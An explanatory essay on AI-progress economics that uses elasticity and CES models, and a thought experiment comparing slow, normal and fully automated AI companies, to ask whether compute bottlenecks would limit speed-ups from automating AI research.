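# Whether bottlenecks on AI progress ease, hold steady or tighten as AI becomes more capable

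## What a slowdown is and how its size can change with capability

AI research is the work of making AI models more capable, or of making equally capable models cheaper to train and run. A researcher thinks of a change to how a model learns, writes the code, tests the change on small models and uses what works in the next large model. Several things limit how fast this work can go. Good researchers are scarce, tests tie up expensive chips, some steps take months no matter who does them, and the easiest improvements tend to be found first. A *bottleneck* is an input or task that limits progress even when the other inputs become abundant.

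AI models now do a growing part of AI research, so the supply of research labour could soon grow much faster than any company could hire. How much this would speed up progress depends on the bottlenecks. Forecasters often assume that bottlenecks will hold back very capable AI researchers about as much as they hold back today's human researchers, but the effect on AI researchers could be larger or smaller.

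### The inputs to AI progress

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as the product of a few inputs. Human researchers and AI systems both supply research labour. Computing power, or compute, has three uses: *inference compute* runs the AI systems, *experiment compute* is used by researchers to test ideas, and *training compute* goes into the final run that produces a finished model. The remaining input is data, meaning the text, demonstrations and practice problems from which a model learns.

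Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only a tenth of its research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Running AI researchers probably took little compute until coding agents arrived, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. AI researchers and their experiments compete for compute because a chip can't run both at once.

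In recent years these inputs have all grown together. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at the leading laboratories has grown by a factor of two to three a year, and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. There are therefore few clean historical cases that show what happens when labour grows and chips do not.

*Software progress* is improvement in AI from better algorithms, data and methods, with the amount of compute held fixed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also count better research management. One measure of software progress is how much training a fixed level of ability requires. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Overall AI progress is faster than software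 progress because companies also use more compute for each new model.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

*Labour uplift* is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. An uplift of four means that a laboratory would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every employee think, type, read and hold meetings four times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes labour uplift from an increase in staff, the share of code that AI writes, and the time that AI saves on last week's tasks. Quadrupling the staff is worth less than quadrupling everyone's speed, because large teams duplicate work and struggle to divide it. Time saved differs from uplift because people with AI tools take on low-value tasks that they would otherwise have skipped.

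The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI's help than it would without it. It is normally smaller than the labour uplift. Redwood Research's rough formula for the speed of software progress is

speed ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute fixed, four times the labour makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which AI labour does not speed up. The multiplier on overall progress is therefore only about 1.75, and doubling overall progress would take about 5.3 times the labour. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation group METR, uses the same exponents and finds that about 3.5 times the labour is enough to double the speed of research and development. Kwa's figure is lower because it leaves out the contribution of larger training runs. Estimates of how much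 AI speeds up AI can differ by a factor of two or more simply because some refer to researchers' labour, some to software progress and some to overall progress.

The exponent on labour in such a formula is an *elasticity*: the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. If v is the speed of software progress and L is research labour, the elasticity of progress to labour is

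ε = (∂v/∂L) × (L/v)

which is the slope of the curve when both axes are logarithmic. At an elasticity of 0.55, one percent more labour buys about 0.55 percent more speed.

Nobody knows this number well. Redwood Research regards anything from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible. Economic theory offers an indirect way to estimate it, because a company that spends its research budget as efficiently as possible will spend on each input a share equal to that input's elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models, which would put the elasticity nearer a third than a half. This inference is loose because it assumes that companies judge correctly what an extra researcher or chip is worth to them, and because salaries' share of training costs may not match their share of all research spending.

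### Three hypotheses about the elasticity

The disagreement over bottlenecks is about what happens to the elasticity of progress to research labour as AI becomes more capable.

- Bottlenecks ease if the elasticity rises.
- Bottlenecks hold steady if the elasticity stays the same. This is the *constant-bottleneck assumption*: a given proportional change in research labour changes the pace of progress by about the same factor at every capability level.
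- Bottlenecks tighten if the elasticity falls.

In the constant case, suppose that progress varies with the square root of research labour, an elasticity of one half. If a laboratory's labour is cut to a fiftieth and its chips stay the same, it slows down by a factor of √50, or about 7. This factor is its *counterfactual slowdown*, the number of times slower progress would be if one input shrank and everything else stayed the same. If its labour instead grew to 50 times the original amount, it would speed up by the same factor. The slowdown doesn't depend on the starting point, so the larger laboratory would also slow down by a factor of about 7 if it then lost the extra labour.

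The symmetry disappears once the elasticity varies. The table uses illustrative figures, not estimates, to compare three cases in which the elasticity today is one half.

| Elasticity as labour grows | At 1/50 of today's labour | Today | At 50 times today's labour | Effect of 50 times less labour | Effect of 50 times more labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 3.5 times slower | 14 times faster |
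| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 times slower | 7 times faster |
| Falls | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 14 times slower | 3.5 times faster |

The rising and falling rows come from a standard economic formula with one extra parameter, the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this parameter to describe how easily research labour can replace compute. The falling row also has a ceiling, which the constant case does not. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that with these settings software progress could never run more than about six times faster than today, however much labour a company added.

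All three rows describe the present in the same way, so even a perfect measurement of today's elasticity would not help us choose between them. Evidence that the elasticity has changed as AI improved could help, as could evidence about laboratories with far more or far less labour per chip than today's.

The table varies only the amount of labour. More capable AI systems add labour, which moves a laboratory along its existing curve, but they may also change the curve. Better researchers might learn as much from a small experiment as others learn from a large one, so the same chips would support more useful work. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that further research could plausibly improve those extrapolations. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI systems may help with only some parts of research and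 lack, for instance, the taste to choose good projects, in which case the remaining human work would limit progress. More labour could make the supply of chips more limiting while better methods make it less so, and the hypotheses concern the net effect.

Cunningham and colleagues write that the elasticities in their model are probably rising, and that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Their elasticity measures how the amount of research effort changes with model capability, whereas the three hypotheses concern how the speed of progress changes with research labour. A rise in their elasticity therefore would not show that bottlenecks are easing, because each new model could add more labour than the last while each unit of labour added less speed.

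### Ratio, delay and exhaustion

A counterfactual slowdown is a ratio between two speeds at one moment. It is easy to confuse with a delay, which is a length of time. Suppose a milestone is two years away at today's pace. If something halves the pace, the milestone arrives after four years, two years late. For a laboratory moving ten times as fast, the same milestone is 2.4 months away, and halving the pace delays it by 2.4 months. The slowdown is a factor of two in both cases, but the first delay is ten times as long. So a forecast in which shortages delay progress by only weeks once AI is very capable does not show that bottlenecks have eased, since faster progress overall could also explain the short delay.

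Some forecasts of delay leave out research labour. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a model in which experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress, an assumption that they call plausible and that also keeps the model simple. Slower compute growth delays milestones in this model, but halving a laboratory's research staff would not slow progress. Because the model sets the elasticity of progress to labour at zero, its delay estimates cannot show whether the real elasticity rises or falls.

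Exhaustion is the gradual using up of easy improvements. It makes progress slower over time for the same effort, and on a graph it can look just like a tightening bottleneck. A small extension of the standard economic model of research separates the two. Let A be the level of software efficiency already reached and E the experiment compute, and write the speed of software progress as

v = k × L^a × E^b × A^(−β)

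Here k is a constant, a is the elasticity of progress to labour, b is the matching elasticity for experiment compute, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If two laboratories have the same chips and have already made the same discoveries, the terms in E and A cancel, and the ratio of their speeds is (L₁/L₂)^a. The growing difficulty of finding improvements slows both laboratories by the same factor, so it doesn't change the counterfactual slowdown. If they run for a year, however, the faster one uses up the easy ideas sooner, and its measured lead in speed shrinks even though a has not changed.

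The distinction already matters for interpreting real figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that models at the AI company Anthropic are now improving about twice as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much labour uplift that doubling would require. If it came entirely from software, software progress would have to run two to three times faster, and with labour and experiment compute equally important, the labour uplift would have to be the square of that, or four to nine. Cotra adds that after several months at the higher pace, the easy ideas have run out sooner than they otherwise would, so keeping up the pace now takes an uplift of perhaps ten. The exponent on labour stays at a half throughout Cotra's model, so the gap between the tenfold uplift and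 the doubled pace does not mean that labour has become less effective.

Forecasters usually summarise exhaustion with the *returns to software research*, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. When AI systems do all the research, better software means more and better researchers. Chan and colleagues explain that progress then accelerates if r is above one and fades if r is below one, provided that nothing else, such as a shortage of experiment compute, limits it.

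### Why the answer matters for takeoff speed

*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI moves from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, the compute of a single leading developer could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such a company employs now. If labour increases a thousandfold, progress under the square-root rule would be about 32 times faster, and a year of progress at today's pace would take between eleven and twelve days. The formula behind the falling row of the table gives a factor of about 5, so the same progress would take ten to eleven weeks. The formula behind the rising row gives a factor of about 200, which reduces the time to less than two days.

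These figures are not very reliable as forecasts. Redwood Research relies on its formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold, extra researchers are worth less than faster ones, and exhaustion would start to have an effect almost at once. But the figures differ enormously, even though the three curves that produce them are indistinguishable at today's level of labour.

The shape of the curve also affects whether an acceleration lasts. In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI progress keeps accelerating even with compute and human labour fixed, because better AI systems do more research, which produces better AI systems. If the elasticity falls as AI labour increases, each round of this loop adds less than the last. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar way to get a temporary "growth spurt", in which AI speeds up some kinds of algorithmic work and the neglected kinds become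 the limit. Chan and colleagues worry that capabilities could advance faster than society can adapt, and ten weeks gives governments and safety researchers more time than two days to notice a dangerous ability and respond.

Chan and colleagues argue that automated research could greatly speed up AI progress, since progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers as today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland make a longer argument using an imagined company of slow researchers. Inferring a large speed-up from a severe slowdown is valid if bottlenecks hold steady or ease. If they tighten, losing researchers could severely slow a laboratory even though adding many more would help little.

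## Arguing from slower researchers to faster ones

No company yet runs hundreds of thousands of AI researchers that think fifty times faster than people, so nobody has seen how quickly one would make progress. The opposite case, a company whose researchers are much slower than today's, is easier to judge. In a May 2025 post on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Ryan Greenblatt, with help from Eli Lifland, uses opinions about slow companies to check opinions about fast ones. They argue that anyone who expects AI research to slow down severely with far less labour should also expect it to speed up greatly with far more, or else explain why the two changes differ.

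### Three companies with the same compute

The argument compares three imaginary companies. An H100-year is the work that one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, does in a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company that has expanded rapidly | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
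| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

NormalCorp stands for a leading AI company in the near future. It has a core of about 300 experienced people and has hired most of its other staff over a few years at high salaries. AutomatedCorp stands for a company in which 200,000 copies of an AI researcher do all the research, each as good as the best humans and 50 times as fast. These numbers match those in *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop, and are similar to Greenblatt's own estimates. The factor of 50 includes a factor of three because AI systems work around the clock. The first AI researchers might be slower and fewer, so AutomatedCorp best represents a company some time after it first automates its research.

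The table gives working time as the staff experience it. If all three companies operate for the same calendar year, AI systems 50 times faster than people do 50 years of work, while people 50 times slower than us do about a week's worth. The table keeps total compute equal by giving SlowCorp more chips for its week and AutomatedCorp fewer chips for its 50 years.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves, so having SlowCorp's staff would slow progress by a factor of at least ten. They argue that the step up from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should matter at least as much as the step down to SlowCorp, so AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times faster than NormalCorp. Their best guess is about 20 times. Both factors of ten are lower limits, so the guess of 20 does not mean that they expect bottlenecks to ease.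 These figures are for algorithmic progress, so overall AI progress would speed up by less.

### Chips that are too fast or too slow for their users

Read literally, the table gives AutomatedCorp an advantage that no real company would have. It has 50 years, so it could devote five of them to a single training run on 50,000 chips. A real automated company would have to fit the same run into a tenth of a calendar year on 2.5 million chips, and some computations can't be split efficiently across that many chips. The table also puts SlowCorp at a disadvantage, because it must find a way to use 500 million chips at once. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore both effects.

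A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* found this hard to do. Ten times as many chips will not generally finish a training run in a tenth of the time, because moving data between the chips becomes the bottleneck. The commenter proposed a version in which every company has 200,000 chips for 50 years and only the hours of work vary. SlowCorp's staff would come in for one four-hour session a year, and their experiments could run in between. The commenter expected this SlowCorp to get a lot more done than the original. If so, some of the original SlowCorp's poor performance comes from its awkward hardware, and AutomatedCorp's hardware would not give it a matching advantage.

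In reply, Greenblatt fixed the example by changing the speed of the chips. Every company gets 10 million chips, but SlowCorp's run 50 times faster than an H100 and AutomatedCorp's run 50 times slower. Each company's chips then do the same work in the same calendar year, and only the staff differ. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that SlowCorp would also need networks 50 times better, permission to collect data from websites 50 times faster, and parts that arrive 50 times sooner. Greenblatt doubted that these things matter much to a single year of AI progress, but was somewhat unsure about the data collection.

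The repair makes the comparison fair, but people may not apply it when they guess. The commenter understood the instruction and still could not ignore the hardware. Anyone who pictures 800 people with a week to program half a billion chips will probably guess too large a slowdown.

AutomatedCorp also has to use some of its compute to run its staff. Greenblatt and Lifland assume a fifth of the total, or about ten H100s for each AI researcher at full speed. Under Redwood Research's formula, losing a fifth of the compute makes research about 10 percent slower, which is a small effect compared with a factor of ten. Experiments that need less compute may also outweigh this loss, because a company that can automate its research will already have made its models much more efficient. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest that such a company could perhaps train a model about as useful as GPT-4 in a week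 on 100 H100s.

### Slower aliens

The argument depends on a premise about the present: today's research labour is not at a special point above which more labour suddenly stops helping. The premise has some initial appeal. Human thinking speed is a product of evolution, which had nothing to do with AI research, and AI companies cannot buy much faster employees at any price. It would be a coincidence if the speed of the human brain were also the speed at which faster thinking stopped being useful to a company with 10 million chips. (Some economists would reply that companies already balance labour against compute, an objection that Greenblatt and Lifland answer mainly from the history of compute growth.)

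To support the premise, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do, whose AI researchers are only as good as our median ones, and who have about as much compute as we have. Making the alien researchers 50 times faster and somewhat better would only bring them up to our level. An alien forecaster considering this change might suspect that it would add little because chips are the real limit. If we believe that SlowCorp would be ten times slower than NormalCorp, we have to conclude that this forecaster would be badly wrong.

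We are now in the alien's position with respect to AutomatedCorp. General reasons for expecting labour to stop helping, such as diminishing returns in most fields of research, would have seemed just as convincing to the alien. Because they led to the wrong conclusion in the alien's case, they are not a good basis for treating our own step up differently. Without evidence about our particular position, we should give about the same answer for both steps. This is the constant-bottleneck assumption applied to two large changes in labour, and the alien argument is a reason to start from it.

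Greenblatt and Lifland accept that evidence about our particular position could overturn the argument. Someone might understand AI research well enough to know that companies already get nearly all they can out of their chips, though Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that anyone can know this without experiments that vary the amount of labour. They add that anyone who holds this view must also believe that researchers in SlowCorp's world would observe something different and so reach a different conclusion.

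That last condition may not be very hard to meet. The aliens have far more compute for each hour of thought than we do. Some of their chips might stand idle while researchers decide what to run, whereas our researchers want more chips than they can get. An alien could notice the idle chips and infer that labour was the scarce input. However, our shortage of chips shows only that more compute would help us now, not how quickly additional labour would lose its value, which is what we need to know.

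The returns to labour must also flatten out eventually. In an extreme case, researchers would have worked through all the useful theory and know the best experiments to run, so further thought would add nothing. Greenblatt and Lifland see no particular reason to think we are close to any such limit. The alien argument supports them, but only as a claim about probability. If SlowCorp would be much slower, the flattening does not begin below today's level of labour, but it could begin anywhere above it, including between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp. A forecaster should therefore expect the step up to be worth slightly less on average than the step down, unless there is a comparable chance that labour becomes more effective as researchers improve.

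### Penalties for parallel work

AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp, but 50 times as many people produce less than 50 times as much research. Economists often model this by counting N workers as N^λ, with λ below one. The penalty probably gets worse as a company grows, which would make the gain from the step up to AutomatedCorp smaller than the loss from the step down.

Greenblatt and Lifland built a correction for this into the table. SlowCorp has only five times fewer staff than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times more. This is roughly equivalent to an exponent of 0.7 for the smaller change and 0.3 for the larger one:

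(4,000 / 800)^0.7 ≈ 3.1

(200,000 / 4,000)^0.3 ≈ 3.2

The arithmetic is correct, and the two changes in staff numbers have effects of about the same size. If the exponent had stayed at 0.7, the 50-fold increase would have had about a 15-fold effect.

An exponent of 0.3 is a severe penalty. In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one participant used an exponent of 0.4, which was about the harshest they had heard of and which they believed came from studies of software engineering. Another commenter still thought the post was too optimistic, because a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and the work of managing them might grow faster than their number. The commenter thought a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a twentyfold one.

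Even if AutomatedCorp's additional staff were useless, its researchers would still be 50 times faster, and speed accounts for most of the company's advantage. With the exponents above, and leaving quality aside, labour falls by a factor of about 154 on the step down and rises by a factor of about 162 on the step up. If the step down slows progress tenfold, the average elasticity is about 0.46, which gives a tenfold speed-up on the step up. If the additional copies add nothing, labour grows by a factor of only 50, and the speed-up is about sixfold. Penalties for parallel work can therefore remove a good part of the speed-up, but not most of it.

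The copies might also be too similar. A large group of human researchers includes people with different training and hunches, and some will try things that others consider hopeless. Copies of one AI system could match any individual in the group and still miss ideas that the group would find. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp has solved this problem. On the other hand, AI systems may coordinate better than people, since they can share what they know more easily.

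The comments also raise the question of whether research is broad, with many lines of work that can proceed at once, or deep, with each discovery depending on the one before. A company can spread additional staff across broad research, but in deep research they mostly wait. Faster thinking helps in both cases, as long as the time between discoveries is spent thinking rather than waiting for experiments to finish.

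### A short week and missing stars

Researchers need a day or two to understand a problem and get their tools working, so a year of research may produce much more than 50 times as much as a week of research. SlowCorp would then do badly partly because of this startup time rather than because it has less labour overall.

As remedies, Greenblatt and Lifland suggest ignoring start-up costs, giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total compute, or asking how long SlowCorp would take to catch up with NormalCorp. They also point out that the effect might work in both directions, since some projects do not fit into a year either, and people with 50 uninterrupted years might achieve more than 50 times as much as people with one. But they concede that the cut to one week probably hurts more than the extension to 50 years helps. If start-up costs used up half of SlowCorp's week, the tenfold slowdown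 would come from a larger cut in useful labour than the table indicates, so labour would matter less than it seemed. The same calculation would then give a speed-up of about eight instead of ten.

Staff quality raises a more difficult problem. SlowCorp loses everyone above the median, including its few best researchers, while AutomatedCorp raises everyone to the level of its best. If a handful of exceptional people choose most of the directions that turn out to matter, losing them would be a disaster, but having 200,000 of them would be only moderately better than having a few dozen.

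Greenblatt and Lifland offer a version without this imbalance. Everyone at SlowCorp would be worse by the gap between a median researcher and the best few, so its best researcher would be as good as today's median. Everyone at AutomatedCorp would be better by the same amount, so its best researchers would be far beyond any human. They chose not to use this version because it is harder to imagine, and because early automated research will probably look more like many excellent researchers than a few superhuman ones. The second reason describes early automation well, but it doesn't remove the imbalance, and removing it would mean relying on intuitions about superhuman researchers, which nobody has any experience with.

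### Research practice suited to today's staff and chips

For every hour a researcher works, SlowCorp has 625,000 hours of chip time, NormalCorp has 2,500 and AutomatedCorp has one. AutomatedCorp runs no more computation in total than the others, so its advantage has to come from choosing and designing experiments better.

One commenter recast the comparison as AutomatedCorp having more people, who can think for longer between experiments. The commenter tentatively expected the returns to longer thought to diminish quickly. The ability to pick good experiments comes mostly from having run experiments, and AutomatedCorp's huge staff would have no more results to learn from than NormalCorp's. This is a plausible way for bottlenecks to tighten. The alien argument applies to the claim about longer thought, since the aliens could equally have said that they already think long enough about each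 experiment. It applies less well to the claim about learning from results, because the shortage of results comes from having so much labour for so few chips, and the aliens have the opposite problem.

The most damaging objection in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* is that a company of today's kind would not know how to use SlowCorp's 625,000 chips per researcher. It could not complete a normal large training run, since those take longer than the week SlowCorp has. If its staff spent a day deciding what to do, a seventh of its compute would go to waste, compared with less than a third of one percent at NormalCorp.

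The commenter explains that AI companies have shaped their methods around the labour and compute they have. The compute used in AI research has grown by more than a factor of ten million since 2012, but over many years, so researchers could adapt their methods along the way. A company that had always been as slow as SlowCorp would use far more chips at once for its large training runs and finish them in a day. It would have put much more effort into software that tries out settings automatically. It would also have discovered one or two years earlier that models give better answers when they use more compute to think, because this turns spare chips into progress without much human work. The commenter still expected this company to be slower than today's companies, but drastically faster than one suddenly put in SlowCorp's position.

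SlowCorp is therefore slower both because it has less labour and because its methods suit a company with more. AutomatedCorp gains from having more labour, but unsuitable methods may hold it back too, although its staff have 50 years of working time to develop better ones. We should therefore infer the speed-up only from the part of the slowdown that comes from having less labour. If unsuitable methods account for a factor of two in a tenfold slowdown, we should infer a fivefold speed-up.

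This objection does not apply to the aliens. They have always been slow, so their methods already suit their circumstances, and comparing them with us means comparing two well-adapted groups. But we have no idea how fast the aliens would make progress. The commenter reported the same difficulty with a SlowCorp that had always been slow. The comparison would be fair, but the commenter had no intuition about it. We can picture a modern company that suddenly loses most of its labour, but this exaggerates the slowdown.

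### The size of the slowdown

The table below applies these corrections to a tenfold slowdown. The corrections are illustrations, not estimates, and the calculation leaves out staff quality.

| Assumption | Speed-up implied by a tenfold slowdown |
|---|---|
| The two steps are symmetrical | 10 |
| Start-up costs use up half of SlowCorp's week | 8 |
| AutomatedCorp's additional copies add nothing | 6 |
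| Unsuitable methods double SlowCorp's slowdown | 5 |
| All three corrections together | 3 |

None of the corrections removes the speed-up, but together they reduce it from ten to three. A forecaster who answers each objection separately could miss this, because a large speed-up remains each time. Still, ten was meant as a lower limit. If SlowCorp were 30 times slower, the three corrections together would leave a speed-up of about six.

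The starting figure matters as much as the corrections, and the thought experiment doesn't supply it. For a cut in labour as large as SlowCorp's, Redwood Research's range of elasticities, 0.3 to 0.7, gives slowdowns of 4.5 to 34 times. Greenblatt and Lifland's tenfold figure falls within this range, but it comes from intuition, not measurement. They acknowledge that the argument works in both directions. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would achieve nearly as much as NormalCorp should, by the same reasoning, expect little from AutomatedCorp.

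The argument makes it hard to believe both that slower and weaker researchers would cripple AI companies and that vastly faster and better ones would barely help, unless one can name an asymmetry large enough to explain the difference. Several critics in the comments separately claim that AI systems will lack some of the abilities of the best human researchers. If they are right, a company like AutomatedCorp will take longer to arrive, but we can't infer from this how fast it would make progress once it exists.

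Greenblatt and Lifland think the most important disagreement about how much automation will accelerate AI is over the size of AutomatedCorp's speed-up, since a factor above 20 would, in their view, probably fit at least three years of overall progress into one. They also accept that experiments could settle more than intuition can. A company could give two teams equal compute, staff one with far fewer people, and leave both alone long enough to adapt their methods. This would replace the guess about SlowCorp with a measurement, but AutomatedCorp's speed-up would remain a guess because the company could not find people to make a team 50 times faster.

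## Whether more research labour can make up for fixed compute

A company that automates its research can multiply its labour much faster than it can add chips. How much it gains depends on how far the extra labour can substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu describe two possibilities. One is that researchers with more time to think can choose and design their experiments better, and so need fewer of them. The other is that researchers eventually have to test each idea on chips, and past some point more thinking can't replace the test.

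### The formula and its ceiling

Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with the *constant-elasticity-of-substitution* formula, or CES. For AI research, the formula is

v = [α × E^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here v is the speed of software progress, E is experiment compute and L is research labour. All three are multiples of their present values, so each equals 1 today. The weight on compute is α, which is between 0 and 1, and the weight on labour is 1 − α. The weight on labour is also the elasticity of progress to labour at today's inputs, so equal weights mean an elasticity of one half.

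The remaining symbol, ρ (rho), sets how easily one input replaces the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable, and a fixed amount of labour can always replace one chip. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes E^α × L^(1 − α), the type that Redwood Research uses. When ρ is negative, labour and compute are *complements*, which means each is less useful without enough of the other. If ρ is extremely negative, progress depends only on the scarcer input.

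Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. If researchers become one percent more expensive relative to chips, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of chips to researchers by σ percent. The inputs are *substitutes* if σ is above one and complements if it is below one. A ρ of −0.4 corresponds to a σ of about 0.7.

To find the ceiling on speed, keep E at 1 and let L grow without limit. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so the labour term disappears. What remains is

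v_max = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 2^2.5, or about 5.7. With ρ = −0.2, it is 2^5, or 32. Without more chips, no number of researchers, however fast or brilliant, could push software progress past that ceiling. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, cites estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. They range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. If ρ is 0 or higher, there is no ceiling.

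### Fifty times less labour and fifty times more

The table applies the formula with equal weights and today's compute.

| ρ | σ | Slowdown from 50 times less labour | Speed-up from 50 times more labour | Speed-up from 1,000 times more labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 31.6 | None |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10.3 | 4.9 | 10.4 | 32 |
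| −0.4 | 0.71 | 14.2 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 25.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

In the row for ρ = −0.4, L^ρ is about 0.21 with 50 times more labour. Its average with the compute term, which is 1, is about 0.60, and raising that to the power of −2.5 gives a speed of about 3.5 times today's. With 50 times less labour, L^ρ is about 4.8, the average is about 2.9, and the speed is about 0.07, or a fourteenth of today's. So the cut in labour slows the company by a much larger factor than the increase speeds it up.

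The word "constant" in the formula's name can mislead here. It refers to σ, which keeps the same value however much labour a company has. The elasticity of progress to labour is a different quantity:

ε = (1 − α) × L^ρ / [α × E^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]

At ρ = −0.4, the elasticity of research output with respect to labour falls as labour grows relative to compute. The same happens at any negative ρ, so compute becomes more limiting even though the substitution parameter is constant. The bottleneck holds steady as that ratio rises only if ρ = 0. If chips also grew 50-fold, the elasticity would stay at one half, because it depends only on the ratio of labour to compute.

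In every row of the table, the slowdown multiplied by the speed-up equals 50, as it always does under this formula when the weights are equal. In the argument from slow companies, Greenblatt and Lifland infer a large speed-up from a large slowdown, but under this formula, with today's elasticity at one half, a larger slowdown implies a *smaller* speed-up.

The inference works again if we don't know today's elasticity, because the size of the slowdown alone doesn't determine ρ. If cutting labour 50-fold slows progress 14-fold, ρ could be −0.4, or it could be zero with a constant elasticity of about 0.68, which is within the range that Redwood Research finds plausible. In the second case, 50 times more labour would speed progress up 14 times.

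### Balanced spending and the history of compute

Greenblatt and Lifland consider an objection along these lines. An AI company chooses how much to spend on salaries and on compute, and it should end up gaining about equally from another dollar spent on either. Both of their imaginary companies, the slow one and the automated one, are far from this balance. They compare this to growing wheat with land and water. A farmer with 100 times less water would harvest much less wheat, but 100 times more water on the same land would hardly help.

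Balance alone does not produce this result. A company at ρ = 0 can also be in perfect balance, and it would lose and gain by the same factor. The wheat example is persuasive because everyone knows that water is a poor replacement for land. So the objection depends mostly on a second premise, that labour is a similarly poor replacement for compute.

Greenblatt and Lifland have two replies. One is that balance applies only to things a company can buy, and companies cannot hire staff who work much faster. They therefore have not been able to keep buying speed until more of it was not worth the price.

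They also reply that the compute available for AI research grew by a factor of more than ten million between 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet helped start the current period of AI research, and 2025. If labour and compute were useful only within a narrow range of proportions, they argue, the field should have left that range long ago.

An illustrative calculation shows how strong this reply is. Suppose that research labour grew a thousandfold over the same years, so that compute per unit of labour grew ten-thousandfold. If the two inputs were in balance in 2012 and ρ is −0.4, the elasticity of progress to compute would now be only about 0.025, and doubling a company's experiment compute would speed up its research by less than two percent. If the inputs are instead in balance today, the same calculation implies that extra labour would have been almost useless in 2012. Neither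 result is plausible, because companies now pay enormous sums for both inputs, and it is hard to believe that better researchers would have made almost no difference in 2012.

Spending patterns support the same conclusion. When one of two complements becomes cheaper, a company that minimises costs spends a smaller share of its budget on it. Computation has become much cheaper relative to salaries, yet AI companies have spent a growing share of their budgets on it. In later comments, Davidson found the historical argument compelling against the simple formula and took it as a further reason to think that ρ is above −0.2, but was less sure that it works against a different version of the bottleneck.

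### Experiments near the frontier scale

In that version, the scarce input is large experiments. A small test may not show what will work in a frontier model, meaning one of the largest and most capable of its time. Researchers then need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu write the number of these experiments as

F = x × E / T

where E is experiment compute, T is the compute that goes into training frontier models, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If they can learn just as much from an experiment a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. In the CES formula, F then takes the place of E.

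A company that has ten times more experiment compute but trains models ten times larger can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. The seven orders of magnitude of growth in compute therefore cancel out, and most of the historical reply no longer holds. Suppose that F stayed flat while research labour grew tenfold, after allowing for duplicated work. At ρ = −0.4, the elasticity of progress to labour would have fallen from about 0.72 to 0.5. The bottleneck would have tightened, but observers would not have seen progress suddenly halt.

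Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments are so important. The size of training runs has grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the world can run substantially fewer of these experiments than it could a decade ago. If they were the bottleneck, Davidson argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is a good argument against the extreme case, in which labour can't replace near-frontier experiments at all. It is weaker against a moderate case, in which labour can partly replace them, because research staff grew quickly over the same decade and may have made up for the drop in experiments. Researchers may also have become better at extrapolating from smaller experiments.

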